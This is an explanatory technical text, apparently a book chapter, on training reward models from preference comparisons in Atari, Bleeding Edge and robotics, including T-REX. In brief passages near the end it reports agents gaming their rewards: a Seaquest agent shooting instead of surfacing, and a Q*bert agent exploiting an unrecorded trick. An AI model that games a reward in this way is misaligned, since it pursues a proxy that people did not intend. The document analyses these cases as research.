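After each layer except the last, the network leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. Without such a step, the six layers could compute only a weighted sum of the pixels. Each value in the fourth layer's 7 × 7 grid depends on a patch 43 pixels wide, about half the width of the screen. The layer of 64 units then combines information from the whole screen, and it holds more than three quarters of the roughly 64,500 weights.

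The agent's action is not part of the input. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* reports that adding it did not improve performance, perhaps because the effects of an action soon show up on the screen.

### Restraining the network

With 64,500 weights and only a few thousand labels, the network can overfit, memorising the training clips instead of learning what made them better or worse. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, the first round of training uses 50,000 batches of 16 pairs, drawn from 500 labels, or from 1,500 when expert demonstrations supply extra ones automatically. The network processes each label between 500 and 1,600 times before the agent starts training on the learned reward.

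The main safeguard is a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which favours simpler functions of the image. The right strength for the penalty isn't known in advance, so the training program adjusts it. When the loss on held-out labels is more than 50% above the loss on training labels, which is a sign of overfitting, the penalty grows by 0.1% per training step. When the gap is below 10%, the penalty shrinks at the same rate. It can double in about 700 steps, and the reward model trains for 6,250 steps after every round of play, so the penalty can change drastically between rounds.

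Several other measures make memorisation harder. The program adds random noise to every pixel, with an amplitude of a tenth of the range from black to white. Dropout switches off randomly chosen filters during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside each convolutional layer to a standard mean and spread. A penalty on the square of the predicted rewards keeps them near zero unless larger values fit the labels better, and the assumption that 10% of answers are random limits the influence of wrong labels. The experimenters did not test these measures one at a time, so it is hard to know which matter.

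Christiano and colleagues also trained three copies of the network, rescaled each copy's rewards, and averaged them. Each copy had its own training set, drawn at random from the labels with replacement, so some labels appeared several times and others not at all. Such a draw misses about $1/e$ (37%) of the labels, which is probably why they held out exactly $1/e$ of them for validation. The program could also send annotators the pairs on which the copies disagreed most. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* drops the extra copies because choosing pairs this way worked no better than choosing at random, and training three networks slowed the updates.

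Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 labels so that the network would give enough weight to the agent's current behaviour, while the later study keeps them all. Discarding old labels wastes human work and makes overfitting more likely, but labels on early clips of aimless play are little help in ranking two competent drivers.

### Scoring frames or scoring whole clips

Summing frame rewards is practical because the agent needs a reward at every step, and a network that scores single steps provides one directly. But each reward depends on only a quarter of a second of play. In Enduro, the last four frames can show the same empty road whether the player has just passed every car in view or has crashed and fallen behind them all.

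A network with a memory can tell these situations apart. A recurrent network processes the frames in order and carries a list of numbers from each step to the next as a running summary of what has happened. Christiano and colleagues suggest using one for tasks in which the current observation leaves out something important, but they did not use one for Atari.

*Preference Transformer* (2023) uses a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to score whole clips. It changes the usual formula in two ways. The reward $\hat r_t$ at each step now depends on everything in the clip up to that step, and each step gets a weight $w_t$ that depends on the entire clip:

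$$S = \sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t.$$

The gap between two clips' values of $S$ then gives the probability of each choice through the usual logistic curve.

The weights come from an attention layer, which *PEARL* (2023), a study of transferring preferences between robot tasks, writes out in full. For each step the network computes two vectors, a query $q_t$ and a key $k_t$, as well as the reward $\hat r_t$. The product $q_i \cdot k_t$ measures how relevant step $t$ is to step $i$. A softmax function turns these products into positive shares that add up to 1, and the layer uses the shares to average the rewards:

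$$z_i = \sum_t \text{softmax}_t(q_i \cdot k_t)\,\hat r_t.$$

The clip's score is the average of $z_i$ over all steps. This score weights the reward at step $t$ by $w_t$, the average share that step received. If all the shares are equal, the score is the mean reward, and the method ranks clips of equal length the same way as summing their rewards would.

Suppose an Enduro clip has 24 frames worth 0.05 each and one frame, a crash, worth −1. The frames sum to 0.2, so this clip would rank above a slow but clean one with a total of 0. If the attention layer gives half of the weight to the crash, the score is −0.475 and the clean clip ranks higher. A network that scores single steps could fix this particular mistake by learning a reward of −2 for a crash. Attention weights help only when the importance of a moment depends on the rest of the clip, as when one collision drops the player behind the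 whole field but the player recovers at once from another.

How to train an agent on such a score is less obvious. *PrefMMT* (2024), which extends the idea by processing states and actions separately before combining them, uses a sliding window. At each time step it passes the last $T$ steps through the transformer, which outputs a reward for each, and gives the agent the last reward. During training on labels, the step being scored can fall anywhere in a clip, but in use it is always at the end, where the network has no information about what comes next. If the agent's policy uses only the last four frames, the same screen may also earn a high reward at one moment and a low one at another, for reasons the policy cannot detect.

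### Early attempts to borrow vision

The Atari reward network starts with random weights, so it has to learn from comparisons both how to recognise a car and how to judge driving. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* describes three attempts to avoid this apparent waste, none of which helped much.

The experimenters tried convolutional layers from a network trained on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs of things like animals and vehicles, and also tried layers with random weights. These changes slightly improved label efficiency in a few games, but the effect was "not very pronounced". The modest gains are reported for pretrained and random layers together, which is a reason to doubt that training on photographs contributed much.

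A second attempt used the millions of unlabelled frames through semi-supervised training, in which a network learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The network was trained to match, on unlabelled frames, the output of a running average of its earlier versions. This brought little improvement and made training less stable. The experimenters suggest this may be because a game's reward is not very continuous in the visual features. Two frames of Pong can look nearly identical although the ball has passed the paddle in only one of them, so a method that pulls similar frames towards similar rewards may blur the difference in reward between them.

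The reward model and the policy have to recognise the same objects, but sharing layers between them destabilised training, and so did copying weights from the policy into the reward model.

Another option is to pretrain the network on footage of the game itself. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) does this for Atari, using preferences between whole demonstrations. Its method freezes all but the last layer of the reward network, so the earlier layers have to supply useful features. Training those layers only on the few available comparisons could cause overfitting, so the method adds tasks that need no human labels. For example, predicting what the screen will look like after an action makes the features represent short-term changes, and predicting how far apart in time two frames are makes them represent long-term progress through the game.

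### Using an agent as the encoder

*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) shows the clearest gain from pretraining in a modern game. The study used Bleeding Edge, a console game in which two teams of four fight on a map of floating islands. Each player starts at one of four points on a small launch island and has to run for about ten seconds to one of three jump pads, which throw the player onto the main island. The researchers wanted an agent that always goes to one particular pad, such as the left one, using only the screen image as input.

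Jelley and colleagues' agent is a transformer with 103 million weights. A convolutional visual encoder turns each 128 × 128 colour image into a list of 1,024 numbers, and the transformer uses the last 32 lists, about three seconds of play, to choose the next buttons and joystick positions. The agent first learned to imitate people from 71,940 recordings of individual players, or 9,875 hours of play. It then reached one of the three pads in 56% of attempts, while an agent acting at random never did. Training it further to imitate 300 successful runs, 100 to each pad, raised the figure to 89% and spread its runs more evenly over the pads. DeepMind had earlier fitted a reward model for an agent trained by imitation in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D house, but Jelley and colleagues focus on how much the agent's existing knowledge helps the reward model.

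To build the reward model, they froze the agent and used the transformer's output at each time step, again 1,024 numbers, as a description of the play so far. A small trainable network reduces each description to three numbers. A second network takes the resulting 300 numbers from all 100 time steps of a run and returns a single score for the whole run. The Atari design instead gives every step a reward and adds up the rewards. The single score can depend on the order of events, but it does not show which moment was responsible for it.

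The comparison model had the same design, except that a random projection replaced the frozen agent. The projection multiplies the pixels of each frame separately by a fixed table of random numbers to produce 512 values, which retain some information about the picture in unorganised form.

With the agent's features, the reward model passed 90% held-out accuracy after about 100 comparisons and reached nearly 100% with 500,000. It beat the random projection at every training size. This is much better than the early Atari attempts at copying weights from a policy. A likely reason is that the agent had finished its imitation training and stayed fixed while the reward model learned, whereas the Atari policy was still changing in response to the reward model that copied its weights.

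### What 100 comparisons means here

No person made these comparisons. A program ranked the runs by a fixed rule: reaching the preferred pad beats reaching another pad, which beats reaching none, and between two runs with the same outcome the shorter one wins. The program then formed every possible pair, so $M$ runs gave up to

$$\frac{M(M-1)}{2}$$

comparisons. Fourteen runs make 91 pairs and fifteen make 105, so "about 100 comparisons" means fourteen or fifteen runs of at most ten seconds each. At the other end of the scale, 1,000 runs give 499,500 pairs.

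The 105 labels are far from independent, because they all follow from one ranking of fifteen runs. There are $15!$ possible rankings, so together the labels carry at most 40 bits. Jelley and colleagues estimate that 100 comparisons would take a person less than an hour. Someone who noted which pad each run reached, and when, could probably produce the labels in a few minutes. The result is more impressive than the headline figure in that the reward model learned from so little footage, but less impressive in that 100 comparisons between 200 different clips, as in an Atari study, would contain much more information.

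The 90% accuracy also needs a suitable baseline. Since 89% of runs reached a pad and the three pads got roughly equal shares, two random runs have the same outcome (right pad, wrong pad or no pad) about 45% of the time, and the shorter run then wins. The shorter run also wins in another 20% of pairs, where only one run reaches a pad and the other lasts until the time limit. A scorer that measured only duration would therefore be right in about 65% of pairs, and in roughly 80% if the three routes take similar times. Duration is easy to detect because the program fills up short runs with black images. An accuracy of 90% is less impressive compared with 80% than with the 50% expected from guessing, though the reward model still had to learn which pad was the right one.

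The test used 1,400 runs that had contributed no pairs to training, which avoided leakage from shared clips. However, these runs came from the same agent as the training runs and covered the same part of one map.

With the random projection, adding comparisons generally raised accuracy when the left pad was the goal, but lowered it to about 20%, far below chance, when the right pad was the goal. Jelley and colleagues suggest that this may be due to where successful runs began, since 84% of those that reached the right pad started from a single point at the lower left. The reward model may have learned to prefer short runs from that point instead of runs that end at the right pad. This explanation is at best incomplete, because the labels also favour short runs, so a preference for them should have raised accuracy.

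The experiment also does not isolate the effect of pretraining. The agent's feature vectors are twice as long as the random projection's and cover 32 time steps instead of one. A transformer with random weights and the same three-second memory would have been a closer comparison, and an encoder trained on general video would have shown whether the 9,875 hours had to come from this game. Jelley and colleagues acknowledge that few games have so much recorded play, and suggest that a model trained on many similar games could make up for the lack of data.

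### Training the agent on the score

Jelley and colleagues then used the reward model to train the agent. The model gave one score at the end of each run, rescaled so that scores on the training runs lay between 0 and 1. The training algorithm, REINFORCE, made every action in the run more likely in proportion to the score, whether or not that action had contributed to it. Training updated only the layers after the transformer and lasted 9,600 runs, about a day of play in real time.

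With the left pad as the target, every reward model, including the one trained on about 100 comparisons, produced an agent that consistently went left, although more accurate reward models generally gave better results. Learning took most of the day, so the researchers added a step called preference fine-tuning. The reward model scores the runs in its own training set, and the agent imitates the best 20% before it starts to practise. This improved results with every reward model, including the one with the smallest training set, where the best 20% was just three runs.

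The right pad looked like the same task in mirror image, but without preference fine-tuning the agent reached it only about 40% of the time after a day of training. The problem was the agent's existing behaviour rather than the reward model, since the version with the agent's features was about as accurate for the right pad as for the left. Of the agent's runs that reached the right pad before this training, only 1% had begun at the two starting points on the right-hand side. Half of all practice runs began at those points, and in them the agent almost never did what the reward model would have scored highly, so there was little of that behaviour to reinforce.

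To check this, the researchers trained the earlier version of the agent, from before the 300 selected runs had narrowed its behaviour. It learned to go left and right about equally well, but it learned more slowly and ended with a lower success rate. The selected runs had made the agent both more competent and less varied. Preference fine-tuning solved the problem in practice by making runs to the right more common before this training began. The agent then learned to reach the right pad almost every time within the same day of training.

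A reward model with 90% held-out accuracy was therefore enough in only one of two nearly identical cases. The outcome depended on which behaviour the agent already produced, which accuracy does not measure.

### Spreading a few labels with a video encoder

The work on Bleeding Edge needed an agent trained on that game. Robotics researchers have instead tried frozen general video encoders that other groups had trained on large collections of footage. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a method, VOTP, that uses such an encoder to turn ten labelled pairs of clips into thousands. The encoder, S3D, has 31 million weights and was trained on HowTo100M, a large collection of clips of everyday human activities.

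VOTP first uses S3D to convert every clip into a list of numbers. It then uses a technique called optimal transport to match the two clips in an unlabelled pair to the twenty clips in the labelled pairs. Each labelled clip starts with the same amount of weight. The algorithm divides this weight between the two unlabelled clips, matching similar clips as closely as it can while giving both unlabelled clips the same total. If an unlabelled clip receives most of its weight from clips that won their comparisons, it probably ought to win too.

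With a single labelled pair, a winner $W$ and a loser $L$, and an unlabelled pair $A$ and $B$, the score in favour of $A$ is

$$\frac{\mu_{WA}\,\mu_{LB} - \mu_{WB}\,\mu_{LA}}{0.25},$$

where $\mu_{WA}$ is the weight that goes from $W$ to $A$, and so on, and the four weights add up to 1. If $A$ gets 0.4 from the winner and 0.1 from the loser, and $B$ the reverse, the score is $(0.16-0.01)/0.25 = 0.6$. With more labelled pairs, VOTP adds up these terms over all of them. It then keeps only inferred labels whose score is far enough from zero. A stricter threshold makes the labels more accurate but leaves fewer of them.

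The method labelled 10,000 pairs of clips of simulated walking robots and 50,000 pairs of clips of a simulated robot arm. The table compares the accuracy of these labels with how well an agent performed after training on recorded behaviour. The hopper and walker rows show a normalised score, and the other four show the percentage of successful attempts.

| Task | Accuracy of inferred labels | 10 labels only | 10 labels plus inferred ones | Correct labels for all pairs | Reward always zero |
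|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half expert data | 90.3% | 89.1 | 105.7 | 101.9 | 53.6 |
| Walker, no expert data | 98.8% | 32.4 | 66.3 | 66.9 | 19.4 |
| Walker, half expert data | 93.6% | 103.4 | 108.1 | 109.6 | 100.7 |
| Open a door | 93.1% | 36.8 | 84.0 | 90.4 | 59.6 |
| Open a drawer | 97.4% | 36.0 | 71.2 | 80.4 | 61.0 |
| Slide a plate | 95.2% | 15.2 | 57.6 | 62.4 | 38.4 |
| Sweep into a hole | 67.0% | 36.0 | 57.6 | 59.0 | 46.6 |

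In most rows, inferred labels did almost as well as correct ones. But some of these rows are weak evidence, as the last column shows. It gives scores for agents trained with a reward of zero at every step, which learned only to reproduce the recorded behaviour. On the walker with expert data, these agents scored 100.7 out of a possible 110 or so, so the reward model hardly matters there. On the sweeping task, labels that were wrong a third of the time seem to have done no harm, but scores with no reward and with correct labels differed by only about 12 points. The walker without expert data is much stronger evidence, because the score rose from 19.4 without a reward to 66.3 with inferred labels. In all four robot-arm tasks, a reward model trained on ten labels alone did worse than no reward at all.

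The experimenters also found that encoders that process a clip as video generally did better than two that process its frames as separate images, particularly on one walker dataset and the door task, presumably because small differences in movement decide which clip is better. They then changed the lighting, textures or background in the unlabelled clips but not in the labelled ones. The average success rate on the door and drawer tasks was 77.6% before these changes and between 73.6% and 81.6% after them. Such robustness could help a reward model for games, since changes of background disrupted the Enduro driver that Christiano and colleagues trained.

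The tests also included a real robot arm, with a person labelling the pairs. With five labelled pairs, the arm lifted a banana in eight of ten attempts when VOTP supplied additional labels and in five of ten when it did not. With ten labelled pairs, it opened a drawer in seven of ten attempts with VOTP's labels and in five of ten without them. Ten attempts are too few to establish differences of this size.

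In the simulated tasks, the video encoder only produces labels. The reward model trained on those labels takes the robot's exact joint positions and speeds as input, not video. A game studio may have comparable internal data, but a reward model that works from the screen alone would have to learn from pixels.

### Building the encoder into the reward model

In *ACWM-RM*, Hong, Ren and colleagues (2026) put a frozen video encoder inside the reward model. Their reward model scores video from world models that generate what a robot's camera would show if the robot carried out a given series of commands. A good video should look right and show the robot doing what the commands specify.

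The encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, learned from video without human labels. It divides each frame into patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, takes the earlier frames and the commands and predicts what these lists should be for the next frame. The reward model compares prediction and reality patch by patch. For patch $n$ of frame $t$ it computes a score $\ell_{t,n}$ and a weight $\alpha_{t,n}$, with the weights in each frame adding up to 1, and the reward for a video of $K$ frames is

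$$R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\sum_{n}\alpha_{t,n}\,\ell_{t,n}.$$

The weights allow a patch that contains the robot's gripper to count for more than a patch of empty table.

Training used 506,300 pairs and no human labels. In 156,300 of them, the same real video appears once with the commands the robot received and once with altered commands, and the reward model should score the version with the correct commands higher. The other 350,000 pair two generated videos, and the preferred one is closer to the real recording by standard measures of image similarity. The reward model correctly predicted 91.6% of held-out comparisons between correct and altered commands. On pairs of generated videos, where the better one followed the commands more closely, it correctly predicted 88.6%.

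For anyone considering a pretrained encoder, the most useful result is that Hong and colleagues' reward model needed prior training on how actions change the scene, in addition to good visual features and half a million comparisons, to judge whether movement in a generated video followed the commands. When they kept the frozen encoder and all the preference pairs but started the predictor from random weights, instead of first training it on real robot videos, accuracy dropped to 85.0% for commands and 62.0% for generated videos. On other robots and scenes, even the complete version got only 66.5% of the comparisons between commands right.

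Hong and colleagues also used the score to improve a world model, raising its result from 14.84 to 16.41 on a measure of how closely the robot's path matched the real one. Training on an alternative score, which infers the commands from the video, lowered the result to 13.21. That score had chosen correctly between real and altered commands 86.1% of the time on real video, but only 70.0% on generated video.

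### From robots to games

VOTP and ACWM-RM come from robotics and simulated control, and neither was tested on a game. Their encoders learned mainly from camera footage, while a game clip may contain flat sprites, health bars, menus and sudden scene changes. In Atari, a point can depend on a ball a few pixels wide. An encoder that ignores changes in lighting and texture might also discard details that small, and no number of comparisons would recover them.

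It is also an open question whether these results would hold with human labels. Programs with fixed rules produced the labels for Bleeding Edge, ACWM-RM and most of the VOTP tests. Several of these rules use measurable outcomes, such as which pad a player reached or how far a robot walked. Features that help predict where a player is heading may help less in predicting which of two fights a spectator would find more exciting. A direct test would freeze a current video encoder, train a small score network on its output using human comparisons of gameplay, and compare its accuracy on unseen runs with that of an Atari-type network trained on the same labels. Jelley and colleagues come closest to this test, but their encoder was trained on the same game and they used no human judgements.

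## Atari experiments with a simulated annotator

Atari was an obvious place to test preference learning at scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts that the 2017 study came soon after DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) had learned to play Atari games from scratch using their scores. Experimenters therefore knew roughly what an ordinary agent could achieve.

### What the program adds and leaves out

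A simulated annotator allows far more runs than people could label. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* tested three training methods with four label budgets on nine games, running each combination three times. That comes to just over a million labels, or about 1,400 hours of human work at the paper's assumed rate of 750 labels an hour. The human-labelled runs covered one training method and two label budgets, with a single run of each.

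A known reward also makes failures easier to diagnose. With simulated labels, an agent can do badly only because the reward model fits the labels poorly or because the agent fails to maximise the learned reward. With human labels, the annotators may also make mistakes or have a goal that differs from the game's. The experimenters could add mistakes to the simulated labels at a chosen rate. Mistakes at the human rate of 5% to 10% did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

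The simulated annotator judges clips only by points, so it misses other things a person would notice, such as progress that has not yet raised the score. Because its labels take no human effort, researchers may also be tempted to use more of them than people could realistically provide. In *RENEW* (2026), a network learned the rules of small puzzle games from simulated comparisons between predicted moves. It needed about a million labels to match the accuracy it reached with 1,000 directly observed moves.

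### Seven games in 2017

Christiano and colleagues started each Atari run with 500 comparisons of random play. They then reduced the labelling rate roughly in proportion to $5/(T+5)$, where $T$ is the number of steps so far in millions. Half of the labels after the first 500 therefore arrived in the first 12 million of 50 million steps, when the agent's behaviour was changing fastest. With 5,500 labels, the simulated annotator compared at most 275,000 steps of play, about 0.5% of the total. Because the agent could not see games end, the annotator treated the end of a game as a penalty in every game except Pong.

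The benchmark was the same learning algorithm, an actor-critic method called A2C, trained on the true score. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained with only 3,300 simulated labels matched it or came close. On Seaquest and Q\*bert, they learned more slowly but eventually approached it. They never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout, though they often cleared the first level of Space Invaders and reached about 20 points in Breakout, or 50 with enough labels. Both kinds of agent failed at Enduro, because random driving hardly ever passes another car and so gives them little to learn from.

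Scores also depended on the learning algorithm. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* later repeated the experiment on six of these games, replacing the actor-critic method with an improved version of DQN. The 2017 agents had been trained with 5,500 labels and the DQN agents with 6,800. The DQN agents scored higher in Breakout (100, up from about 20) and Enduro (1,600, up from 0), but lower in BeamRider (3,000, down from about 10,000) and Q\*bert (5,800, down from about 13,000). Extra labels had less consistent effects. When the budget doubled from 3,400 to 6,800, the DQN agents' score rose from 40 to 100 in Breakout but fell from 4,000 to 3,000 in BeamRider. With three runs per condition, some of these differences are probably due to chance. But the score of 0 in Enduro clearly reflects how the agent explored more than whether comparisons can convey the goal.

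### Taking the method apart

Christiano and colleagues also ran ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one part of a method at a time, using 5,500 simulated labels on Atari and 700 on simulated robots. With 700 labels, the full method performed nearly as well on the robots as training on the true reward, and with 1,400 it performed slightly better. The researchers suggest that the learned reward may have guided the robots better because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

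Collecting all the labels at the start did the most damage and produced the endless Pong rallies. Training on numerical totals instead of comparisons consistently hurt performance only on the robots. Other ablations used one reward network instead of three, chose pairs at random, or dropped the penalty on large weights. The single-network version also chose pairs at random, so the fair way to test the benefit of averaging is to compare it with the three-network version that did the same. Each Atari curve averages only three runs, too few to detect a small benefit.

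The experimenters tested clip length only on the robots, where they replaced 1.5-second clips with single time steps. The difference was large, and they judged that single steps would have needed significantly more comparisons for the same result. They did not run this test on Atari because the reward network already takes four successive frames as input. The reasons for using 25-step clips on Atari are therefore the annotators' experience and the practical advantage that longer clips produce fewer ties.

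### Why rare points waste labels

Suppose a game awards a point on one step in 500, at random, and never more than one in a clip. A program comparing two single steps would find a difference in only 0.4% of pairs. With clips of 25 steps, about 5% of clips contain a point and about 9% of pairs have a winner. Roughly 46 of the first 500 labels would be preferences and the rest ties, compared with two preferences for single steps.

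A model that gives every frame the same reward fits every tie perfectly, so only the few labels that prefer one clip can correct it. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) describes the same problem in tasks that give reward only at the goal, where adding up rewards makes comparisons from the early and middle parts of a run meaningless.

### Adding an expert's demonstrations

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* proposed to remedy this by first showing the agent some good play. An expert game tester recorded three to nine games of each title. The agent started by imitating these recordings, so even the first clips for comparison contained some purposeful play. It then trained on the learned reward but kept the recordings in memory permanently. An extra term in its loss pushed its estimated value for the expert's action above those of all other actions.

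A third version also generated labels from the recordings. It paired each clip from the agent's initial play with a random clip from the expert and marked the expert's as better. The initial 500 comparisons contain 1,000 clips, so this added 1,000 labels without querying the annotator.

The table compares average scores. Both columns for learned rewards use 6,800 simulated labels, and the column with demonstrations also includes labels taken from the demonstrations without asking the annotator. The last column comes from an earlier study that used the same demonstrations and algorithm with the true score.

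| Game | Expert | Learned reward, no demonstrations | Learned reward, with demonstrations | True score, with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | – | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | – | 52,000 | 42,500 |
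| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

With demonstrations, agents trained on the learned reward outscored those trained on the true score in Pong and Private Eye. They reached between 60% and 80% of the true-score result in four games, a third or less in Hero and Breakout, and 4% in Seaquest. The experimenters consider the comparison unfair because their labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience, while the other agent received every point. This is a reasonable defence of the method's efficiency, but the gap still matters to someone who wants a competent player.

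The agent failed on Seaquest partly because of the experimental set-up. The submarine must surface for air or the game ends, but the agent could not see the game end and received only a small penalty for it. It more than made up for that penalty by shooting enemies instead of surfacing.

Demonstrations mattered most where random play scores no points. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone, and in Hero extra labels didn't help without demonstrations. In Q\*bert, 1,133 labels with demonstrations beat 6,800 without them. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement. Demonstrations also take less human time than labels. The full set for each game contains between 12 and 84 minutes of play, while 6,800 labels take about nine hours, though this comparison excludes the time the expert spent learning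 to play.

An agent trained on demonstrations and ordinary comparison labels beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, and in six games it did so at every label budget. In Private Eye, the comparisons made the agent much worse unless the free labels were added. The free labels also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, but they hurt in Breakout, where the expert never used the winning strategy of tunnelling through the wall to bounce the ball along the top.

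Imitating the expert lowered the agent's score in Enduro, where the agent could outplay the expert. The expert averaged 641, while the agent reached 1,600 without demonstrations and 1,200 with them. Gradually removing the term that favours the expert's actions helped in Enduro but lowered scores in games that depend on demonstrations, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) trains the reward model on demonstrations and preferences throughout, instead of imitating first and comparing later. Its method, LEOPARD, treats each good demonstration as better than anything the agent has done so far, and updates these comparisons as the agent produces new behaviour. LEOPARD clearly beat the two-stage approach on four tasks, including a simple lunar-landing game, with 16 runs per condition. The simulated annotator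 was less reliable than the Atari one because it chose at random, with probabilities from the logistic curve.

No mixture of data was best on all four tasks. Demonstrations alone did best on two, including the lunar lander. The demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, and a learner would seldom outplay them. Enduro would be a harder test, because a rule that always ranks the expert above the agent becomes wrong once the agent drives better. Brown, Ek and Mullins list video games among the tasks still to try.

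### Did the reward model fit?

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* reports two checks of the reward models. The first compared the training loss with its lowest possible value, 0.693 times the share of ties. The loss stayed fairly close to this minimum in BeamRider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It was 50% to 100% above the minimum in Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest, and more than four times the minimum in Enduro.

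The ratio of loss to floor is a poor guide, though, because it depends strongly on ties. In the example with one point per 500 steps, about 91% of pairs tie and the floor is 0.63. A model that gives every frame the same reward has a loss of 0.693, only 10% above the floor. A loss close to the floor in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye is therefore weak evidence of learning.

The opposite happens in games with few ties. If 5% of pairs tie, the floor is 0.035. But the reward model assumes that one answer in ten is random, so even a confident correct prediction has a loss of 0.051. If the plotted losses include this correction, a perfect model would have an average loss of 0.083, more than twice the floor. This may contribute to Enduro's bad ratio, along with the many nearly identical clips that differ by a point. The check also uses training labels, so a low loss could partly reflect memorisation.

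The second check, which plotted learned reward against true reward, is more informative. With simulated labels, the two generally rose together over 25 steps, and more closely over 1,000 steps, or a little over a minute of play. This was also true in Montezuma's Revenge, where the loss had been uninformative. The experimenters conclude that the reward model did not cause the poor scores in most games, which leaves the agent's failure to maximise the reward as the remaining explanation.

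That conclusion may be too generous. The plots show only the best of three runs for each game, so a run in which the agent learned the wrong behavior from a flawed reward model was unlikely to appear.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

Labeling random pairs seems wasteful when labels are scarce, so Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, had each of their three reward networks predict which clip would be preferred, and kept the pairs whose predictions varied most. Suppose the networks give the left clip a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being preferred. The average is 50%, the same as if all three had predicted 50%. But when the predictions differ this way, at least two networks must be wrong, and a label could show which. If all three predict 50%, they agree that the clips are about equally good.

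The method did not reliably help, and in the ablations it produced worse results than random choice on some tasks. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, which used a different learning algorithm, also reports no improvement, though only in a single sentence without figures.

This is a surprising contrast with Wilson and colleagues' hill-climbing car, where the learner needed only a tenth as many questions when they were well chosen as when they were random. Their learner had to find a policy built from a few hand-made features, so a good question could rule out many possibilities at once. The Atari network is far more flexible, and three copies trained on overlapping labels give only a crude estimate of its uncertainty. The copies' predictions may also differ most on very unusual clips that the agent will soon stop producing. Christiano and colleagues would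 have preferred to choose questions by how much the answer was likely to help, but left that to later work.

They also doubted that saving labels would matter much longer. A day of computing for one Atari run cost about $25, and five hours of labelling cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) still calls data collection a critical bottleneck, though it focuses mainly on language models, which need more demanding judgements than Atari games do.

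*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) favours pairs with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty about that reward, and ranks candidates across all stored play instead of drawing a small batch. With simulated labels on robot-arm tasks, the method learned from fewer samples on average than earlier ones. But it also steers the robot towards behaviour for which its predictions are uncertain, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the choice of pairs. The input was the robot's own sensor readings, so the method didn't have to learn to interpret images.

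### Learning from twelve ranked recordings

T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) does not query the annotator once training begins. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, started from 12 recordings of complete games, played by an agent at successive stages of its training and ranked from worst to best by true score. The ranking gives a preference for each of the 66 pairs of recordings, but it carries at most 29 bits of information because 12 recordings have only $12!$ possible orders.

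The method uses this information to label much more footage. It picks two recordings at random and cuts a clip of 50 to 100 observations from the worse one. It then cuts an equally long clip from the better one, starting at the same point in the game or later, and labels this second clip as preferred. For most games, the network, almost the same as in the earlier Atari studies, was trained on 6,000 such pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Many of these labels must be wrong, since good games contain dull moments and bad ones contain lucky shots, but the method relies on the errors averaging out.

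The rule about starting points worked better than random cuts. It prevents the start of a good game from being compared with the end of a bad one, and it encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses. In Breakout, the screen with the highest predicted reward had many bricks missing, and the one with the lowest had none. The reward model had learned to assign higher rewards to screens with more of the wall cleared, whereas the game awards points when a brick breaks.

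A new agent then trained on the learned reward for 50 million frames. The table compares its true score with the scores of the best recording and of an imitation method that, like T-REX, used only the screen images and not the player's actions.

| Game | Best recording | Imitation | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 |
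| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |

T-REX outscored the best recording it learned from in seven of eight games, which imitation cannot be expected to do. In five of them, its predicted total reward also tracked the true score when the game was played much better than in any recording. The screen it rated highest in Space Invaders showed every alien destroyed, though no recording had got that far.

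These results are less impressive than they look, because each is the average of the best of three runs, and the recordings were weak. Against the agents trained with demonstrations and 6,800 labels, T-REX scored higher in Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest but lower in BeamRider, Enduro, Hero and Pong. Brown and colleagues say those agents used 3,400 labels, but the agents' scores come from training with all 6,800. In Enduro, short stretches produced an agent that scored nothing, so the experimenters switched to whole recordings, keeping only one frame in every three to six. Without the true score, they would have had to find the problem by watching the agent drive.

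Q\*bert has by far the largest gain, but its learned reward tracked the true score badly. The agent had found a repeatable way to score points by luring an enemy off the edge, a trick that appeared in none of the recordings. In Pong, the reward model learned to give higher rewards to long, close games. The agent's training may have reinforced this, because it mapped every reward to between 0 and 1, so each extra step of play earned some reward.

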